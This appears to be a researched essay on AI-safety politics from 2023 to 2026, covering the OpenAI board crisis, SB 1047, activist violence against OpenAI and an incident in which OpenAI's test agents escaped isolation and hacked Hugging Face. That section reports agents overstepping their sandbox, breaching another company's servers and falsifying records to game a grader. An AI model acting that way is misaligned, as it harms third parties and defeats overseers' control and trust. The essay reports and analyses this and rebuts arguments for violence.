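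Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. On Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered Altman and his colleagues jobs, and 745 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he deeply regretted his part in removing Altman. Altman was back by 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

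The board gave no explanation, so other people suggested that believers in AI doom had tried to stop a company that was moving too fast. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wondered whether it was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup". "EA" is effective altruism, and "decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for anyone who wants AI development slowed or regulated. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk publicly asked what had scared Sutskever enough to want to fire Altman. Rumours also spread about a secret breakthrough called Q*.

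The story had some basis. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, noted that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement. Shear had written in September that if AI was progressing at a speed of 10, the world should aim for 1 or 2. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, and Altman had wanted her off the board because of it. When executives warned her during the crisis that the company might collapse, she replied that this could be consistent with its mission.

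### What the participants later said

But within three days, an OpenAI executive had told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, and Shear had written that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

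The fullest accounts came from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. At the trial in 2026, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley recalled "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Directors with ties to effective altruism were not the only people who had complained. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Before the firing, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern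 of lying" and included many screenshots from Murati.

Sutskever's account of the timing fits a dispute about trust better than a sudden scare. Under oath in October 2025, he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. He also admitted that the process was rushed, that he had relied on second-hand information, and that it had not occurred to him to check several claims with the people involved.

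Altman disputes the charge. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The witnesses also had interests at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the decision they were defending, while Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Musk, whose lawyers used their evidence, owns another competitor, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that he presented himself as defending OpenAI's original safety mission. But Sutskever wrote the memo in 2023, before Musk sued and before Sutskever and Murati founded their companies, so neither the lawsuit nor those companies can explain it.

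Safety came into the dispute mostly because the directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them about it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. One allegation in the memo was that he had misrepresented whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever later conceded that he did not know whether the review had taken place. A board judging whether a model is safe depends on what the chief executive tells it. McCauley made this connection in her testimony, saying that she doubted the board's oversight when the stakes for safety were about to rise. A director could share this concern and still want AI to advance quickly.

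### How the wrong story did damage

The board crisis was unusually good material for what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, people who publicise an event to spread a belief. It was vivid, and they could blame it on effective altruism, which many in the industry already disliked. Two weeks earlier, a jury had convicted the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Roberts began by noting that two Sams had seen their companies implode in successive Novembers, and predicted that the affair would make the movement even less popular. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. The board's silence helped those who blamed the movement. Toner did not explain the decision at length until May 2024, and most of the sworn testimony became public only in 2025 and 2026.

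The story gave people who worried about catastrophe a lasting reputation for fanaticism and incompetence. They seemed willing to destroy a company worth more than $80 billion, and they had lost within five days. The charge of incompetence holds up fairly well against later evidence, but the charge of fanaticism mostly does not, because the directors' main complaint was one that any board might make about any chief executive.

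The 97% of employees who signed the letter had many reasons to do so, so their signatures don't show that they all opposed the safety camp. A pending share sale would have let staff sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Murati distrusted him but wanted him back because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever said that he signed to save it. Nobody surveyed investors or executives before and after the crisis, so we don't know how much it damaged the safety camp. Much of the evidence is hostile remarks by people who were probably hostile already.

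Departures from OpenAI in 2024 partly restored the critics' credibility. In May Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led the company's research on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded their team, and later in the year it dissolved another that studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on that second team, left and later testified that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. Days after Leike resigned, the news site Vox revealed that departing staff had risked losing their shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI. This gave people reason to doubt that the employees' letter had shown there was little to complain about.

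### California's SB 1047

The first major test of whether a lawmaker could act on the warnings was a California bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. In its final form it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a scale that no model then on the market was known to have reached. Their developers would have had to:

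- write and publish a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down;
- test before release whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage;
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. It would not have required developers to get government approval before releasing a model. It combined liability and transparency rules with some elements of mandatory testing, and was milder than the scheme Amodei would propose two years later.

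Wiener weakened it during the summer, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic.

| | Earlier versions | As passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of the developer | Give "reasonable assurance" that the model will not cause critical harm | Take "reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Regulator | A new state agency for frontier models | No new agency, but a board to set some of the rules |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
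| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Possible before any harm | Penalties mainly after harm or when a threat is imminent |

Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Executives of OpenAI and Google had signed the statement on extinction 15 months earlier, but it did not commit them to any policy.

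Several opponents described the bill as the work of extremists. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told the *Financial Times* that it created huge liabilities for "science-fiction risks". Yann LeCun blamed "a handful of delusional think-tanks". The start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that developers could go to prison, although the perjury clause covered only people who lied to the state. Critics also accused Hendrycks of seeking profit through a safety-testing start-up he had co-founded, and he gave up his shares in it. Democrats raised more moderate objections. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked the governor to veto it if it passed.

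The attacks on the bill's backers resembled those of November 2023, but the board crisis did not necessarily cause them. Suspicion of effective altruism predated the crisis, and investors had financial reasons to oppose new liability whoever proposed it. The crisis also gave the bill's supporters material for their case. Two researchers who had resigned from OpenAI wrote to the state's leaders that they had lost trust in the company to develop its systems safely, a complaint close to the directors' own.

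Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, so a state politician could evidently vote for such rules without great fear. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Taken at face value, his objection supports a broader law. Two weeks earlier, he had also spoken of a possible chilling effect on the industry, on which California's economy depends heavily. But he wrote in his veto message that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe before acting, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law based on transparency.

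### The change of tone in Paris

The summit after Bletchley Park and Seoul took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment. J. D. Vance, the new American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also turned the old suspicion of regulatory capture into official policy, advising governments to ask who would benefit when a large company requested a rule.

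About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not, though Britain objected partly because it thought the text said too little about national security. Von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, presented a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, and the Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability the same week. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In March *Wired* reported that the American government had removed the words "AI safety" from its instructions to scientists working with its own institute.

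The British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities after its name changed. But if officials avoid a word because of how it sounds, using it has become a political liability, whatever they privately think of the risk.

### Other causes of the reversal

The board crisis explains little of what happened at the Paris summit. In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, 16 companies, including OpenAI, promised at the Seoul summit to publish plans for handling severe risks. If the crisis had discredited safety concerns among governments, the Seoul summit would probably not have produced that promise.

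The election of November 2024 fits the timing much better. The Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The election explains Vance's speech, but it explains Britain's position only indirectly. The Labour government that took office there in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Its ministers also wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington, and either motive could explain Britain's position.

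Rivalry with China added pressure just before the summit. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a low reported cost. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. These events made the existing argument that caution would hand the lead to China much easier to believe.

Commercial stakes, which had been growing throughout, explain the companies' resistance to SB 1047 better than any change of belief does. Signing a sentence about extinction had committed them to nothing, while the bill would have created legal duties. FTX collapsed in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and warnings about AI still became more acceptable in 2023. The collapse therefore cannot by itself explain why they later became less acceptable. But it did make a connection to effective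 altruism embarrassing, and the board crisis gave opponents an opportunity to exploit that.

Another likely cause is that companies had trained models well beyond GPT-4 without the disaster that many people thought the signatories had predicted. Most of the signatories had been warning about systems that did not yet exist, so the absence of a disaster was weak evidence against them, but it made their warnings easier for politicians to ignore.

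## What happened when opponents of AI turned to violence?

### Stop AI and the OpenAI lockdown

In February 2025, police in San Francisco arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of OpenAI's office. Members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, have gone to jail for such blockades. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI, a larger campaign to halt the development of the most dangerous models. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says she expelled both men because they wanted to break the law in protest (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

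Stop AI says it has always ruled out violence. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Wynd Kaufmyn, a protester who went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors, a nonviolent crime, and used the publicity to appeal to the heads of AI companies. People who protest in this way want the public to see them accept the punishment.

In November 2025, Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during a dispute and, according to Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, punched Hall. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared within days. Its members feared that he would attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police. On 21 November, OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to "murder people" at the company's offices, and Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes an internal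 message about an activist's interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A member of OpenAI's security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. The accounts of the punch and the threats come from other people, and he has not been there to answer them.

### The attacks of April 2026

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a metal gate, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene. According to the federal complaint, he told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

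Prosecutors allege that the man accused of attacking Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail planned for weeks and travelled to California to kill Altman. They say he carried kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes a passage in which the writer says he must "lead by example" if he is going to "advocate for others to kill". Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police also looked into a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

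He faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. They carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces two federal charges, one for destroying property with explosives and one for possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law can mean a firebomb. The US attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, but federal law has no separate crime of that name.

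Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and said he was suffering from acute psychosis. He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. At a bail hearing later in May, Judge Kenneth Wine found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, but accepted that he might be "seriously mentally ill", according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The finding justified holding him before trial but did not settle his guilt. In July the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. His diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not pursuing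 that for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Two days after the firebombing, two people allegedly fired a gun near Altman's home. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reported about a week later that the first suspects were out of jail and the investigation was still open. The police had announced no motive for the shooting, and it may have had nothing to do with AI, though news stories often mention it together with the firebombing.

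### Who was to blame?

Altman responded within hours, before the public knew anything about the suspect. He posted a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He linked the attack to a critical *New Yorker* profile of him, which he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. He also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

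Once reporters found Moreno-Gama's writings, the blame shifted from the *New Yorker* to safety advocates. In an online essay, "A Eulogy for Man", he had predicted human extinction and praised the warrior willing to kill for his ideas. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that he wrote on PauseAI's public forum in December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and that a moderator warned him about calls for violence. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages there over about two years and had no other role in the group. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

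Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argued that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when a follower takes extreme action. On this view, apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if no speaker mentions violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had argued similarly after the lockdown at OpenAI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences.

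PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy but wrong to conflate people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. PauseAI added that frightened people with no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. The *Gizmodo* essay pointed out that Lehane's own employer had spread the same fear. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

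Weiss-Blatt's claim about cause and effect is plausible. If the document is genuine, the suspect took his reasons from the debate about extinction. His illness does not rule this out, since the content of delusions often comes from the news. But millions of people have heard the same warnings from scientists, executives and a British prime minister, and almost none of them has attacked anyone. The warnings may have affected only the choice of target by a man who was already becoming ill, or they may have had a larger effect. A single case is not enough to tell which.

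Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, speech counts as unprotected incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A forecast that AI will kill everyone falls far short of that test, just as a doctor who says that cigarettes kill is not inciting attacks on tobacco executives. People can be careless without breaking the law, but asking safety advocates to say less also does harm if the danger is real, and the attack is not evidence of whether it is.

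### Does a belief in extinction justify violence?

A more ambitious version of the charge treats violence as the logical conclusion of the belief. The *Gizmodo* essay asks how anyone could hear a powerful person predict the end of the world and simply accept it. It recalls the film *Terminator 2*, in which Sarah Connor sets out to kill the researcher whose work will lead to the machines' uprising. The reasoning goes like this:

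1. If AI companies continue, they will probably kill everyone.
2. It is right to use violence against people who would otherwise kill everyone.
3. Therefore it is right to use violence against the people who run AI companies.

If this argument were valid, peaceful safety advocates would be either insincere or dangerous. But the second step is tempting only if violence would prevent the deaths, and there is little reason to think it would. If an attacker killed the head of an AI company, its staff, computers, investors and competitors would remain. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and a 20% chance of raising it by one point because it discredits safety advocates and makes companies more secretive. On average, the attack would raise the probability by 0.1 points. The result is the same whether the attacker initially put the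 risk at 20% or 90%.

This reply depends on the numbers, and someone who expected to inspire a wave of further attacks would choose different ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when many people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its value. If 1,000 people who worry about AI each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that violence would help, the probability that at least one of them does so is 63%. Anyone who finds that hundreds of equally worried people have considered violence and rejected it therefore has good reason to suspect their own reasoning. An uncertain danger can still justify a law, since a later government can repeal it, but it doesn't justify an irreversible act like killing someone.

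Most people also accept moral limits on what they may do for a good result. Few think a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Killing in defence of others is an exception, but it normally requires an imminent threat and no less harmful way to stop it. Killing a chief executive because a future product might cause a disaster doesn't meet that standard while people can still turn to legislatures and courts, and killing the guard at the gate doesn't come close. Some philosophers think such limits give way when the stakes are high enough, and few stakes are higher than human extinction. For them, the case against violence has to rest on the first two replies.

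Critics often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, in which he argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international ban. A person can support that without accepting private violence, just as most people want the police, but not their neighbours, to be able to use force. Still, an unstable reader may remember the airstrike and forget that states would carry it out to enforce a ban.

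The belief that AI may cause human extinction does not by itself justify violence. It becomes more dangerous in someone who is certain that it will and that peaceful methods have failed, because that person has already dismissed most of the arguments against violence. This is a reason to worry more about messages of hopelessness than about high estimates of risk. It also gives some support to the view of Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, who told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

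### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect, in which a movement's extremists change how people see its moderates, can help or hurt the moderates. A campaigner who asks Congress for a pause in AI development may look reasonable next to someone who throws firebombs, and officials may prefer to deal with the campaigner. But the public may instead decide that the two are much the same.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, although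 its description had not changed. A radical agenda without radical tactics had no such effect.

Violence by some opponents of AI may reduce support for the movement as a whole. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about either mild protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to the cause.

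Reading about violence in an online study is very different from living through it. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied how the unrest that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 affected voting that November. Places with more violence may have differed from others in ways that also affected voting, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violence itself. Rain in April made violence less likely by keeping people at home, but there was no other obvious way for it to affect votes in November. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. In counties near nonviolent protests, by contrast, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Wasow measured votes for parties, not support for moderate organisations, and unrest in more than 100 cities is a much larger shock than a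 fire at one gate.

The experiments suggest that the effect of violence on peaceful campaigners depends largely on whether the audience sees them and the attackers as separate groups. Peaceful campaigners struggled to maintain that distinction in April 2026. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about a firebomb on landing. *Fortune* ran an Associated Press story, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), under a headline that called the suspect an "AI doomer", a label that other writers apply to Amodei. Lehane divided people into those who expect AI to bring abundance and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity, with no category for moderates. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that division, since the moderates want rules that would bind it.

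Yet support for new rules remained acceptable. Amodei proposed mandatory testing two months after the attack, and a month later more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to pace development. This does not show that the firebombing made them look moderate by contrast, because they had never been close to Stop AI and the models had meanwhile become more capable. The attack probably hurt the protest groups for a while and had little effect on people who worked in the industry. This conclusion is based on a few headlines, remarks by people with something to gain, and the timing of two proposals that probably had other causes.

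## What changed after the Hugging Face break-in and the Coxon resignation?

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three months after the firebombing, an incident at OpenAI turned attention from the opponents of AI to AI itself. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its newest models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. From 11 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although no human had told them to.

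Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had entered its network, but it did not know whose. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face initially said the intruder had reached several credentials and a few internal datasets, and that the company had found no tampering with the models it hosts, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's technical report in late August described a larger intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their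 models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### What METR established

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no fee, though they used about $400,000 in free credits to run its models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left for one another and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

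OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most of the misbehaviour began with tasks that no agent could solve honestly. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks mentioned in the messages were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer without doing the task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to check their method too. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that their cheating would pass, whereas early news reports had said that they were stealing answers. OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

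Some agents noted that attacking another company went beyond their task, but joined in anyway. This counts against the idea that they simply lacked the information to recognise this. But Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, found little sign of hostility towards people. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), he writes that the agents tried to falsify records of their work to deceive the grader, but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

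OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out how good the company's safeguards were, how far the intrusion went and how well OpenAI responded. The investigation covered essentially one week, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Because the records were so long, the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

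### A warning shot or a failure of containment?

In this debate, a warning shot is a limited accident that reveals a larger danger early enough for people to act on it. OpenAI used the term for its own failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also accepted the need for "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks. The company locked away the model mainly responsible and postponed some training. It had reason to do so because its written policy promises to halt work on any model with "critical" hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Safety experts thought the model had that level of ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

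People outside the safety camp accepted parts of this reading. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, agrees that the agents had "gone rogue", but its *On the Loose* (2026) adds that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. That limit is important because OpenAI could still stop the agents by ending the test.

Several security academics objected to the word "rogue". Oli Buckley of Loughborough University said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. He compared the agents to a dog sent to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and the fault lies with whoever left the gate open. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey similarly told Scientific American that the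 agent did what OpenAI asked, and cheated.

OpenAI's report supplied good evidence for this view. In May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call let the test continue. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring whole sequences of an agent's actions, which Casper considers standard practice. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

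Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that it is misleading to say the agents did as OpenAI asked, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the result as a misaligned AI going rogue, though it grants that the AI was in some sense following instructions, since OpenAI presumably never thought to forbid hacking other companies. The owner in the dog story would not mind much which ball came back, but OpenAI did mind that its agents had hacked another company.

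The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what would prevent a repetition. If the sandbox was the only problem, a stronger one will be enough. If the agents' conduct was also a problem, a stronger sandbox will help only until a model can escape it, and models are improving at the same skill that got these ones out. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, made that point to Live Science. The evidence from training supports the second view. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles by forbidden means, which can make such behaviour more common. A stronger sandbox would have stopped the attack, but it would not have removed the models' tendency to behave this way.

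Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, describes a "huge blind spot" in AI policy in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). One gap in the ladder of policies is that mandatory testing comes before a release, but OpenAI had no plan to release the model that led this attack.

### Was it publicity?

Some people were suspicious again, as they had been of the extinction statement in 2023. On Bluesky, people told Platformer's columnist that a company dependent on investors had every reason to say its model was terrifyingly powerful. The columnist, who discloses that a fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and drawn the attention of law enforcement.

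The order of events is better evidence than OpenAI's embarrassment that the incident was not a publicity stunt. Hugging Face, which had no OpenAI product to promote, reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The newsletter Obsolete suggests that OpenAI was open about the attack because hiding it would have turned its own employees against the company.

A weaker version of the charge is more reasonable. Buckley advised readers to "separate the technical evidence from the marketing narrative", since an AI company benefits from appearing both powerful and responsible. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) complains that journalists repeated the industry's account without much scrutiny, and objects to writers who described the agents as founding "civilizations". He is right that no independent party has examined the safeguards. But he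 goes too far in saying that the agents were coordinating as instructed, because METR and OpenAI both say the agents in these tests were supposed to work alone.

He also criticises Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, for posting that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze" agents. Lieu's language is melodramatic, but METR did find that one agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and that some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest. Even an accurate report of these findings can give readers the false impression of an army.

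### The argument about open models

The break-in also gave both sides new arguments in the older dispute over open and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, whereas a closed model stays with the company that made it. Hugging Face, which has long favoured open models, said that a closed model refused to help investigate the attack, so the company used a Chinese open model instead. The leading American companies had restricted their models' use in cybersecurity partly because the White House insisted on it.

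Within days Nvidia organised a letter against a ban on open models and an alliance of more than 40 organisations to build open tools for defence. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, explains why others worry about open models. Many experts think these models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, so an open model might be capable of a break-in like July's by Christmas. Users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model once it is on thousands of computers.

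Amodei denied wanting a ban and said that mandatory testing should cover both open and closed models. David Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, saying it trains on other people's work but calls it theft when competitors train on Anthropic's.

Both sides drew stronger conclusions from the incident than it supports. Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders need a capable model that will help them. This could be an open model or a closed one that vetted defenders can use without the usual restrictions. The attackers were closed models whose maker had loosened the safeguards, so the incident is evidence about models' hacking ability, but not about who should be able to download such models.

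### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On the evening of 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He added that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this warning was not a marketing stunt.

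Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to carry on.

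Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei still kept building frontier models, and published an essay on pacing them.

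So Coxon and his former colleagues agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Hubinger thinks a careful company at the frontier is better than none, and Coxon no longer found that reason good enough. Their agreement is strong evidence for Coxon's claim that people inside these companies believe AI could kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. A 10% probability for something that has never happened is a personal judgment, and colleagues who talk every day do not form such judgments independently.

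### The audience and the politicians

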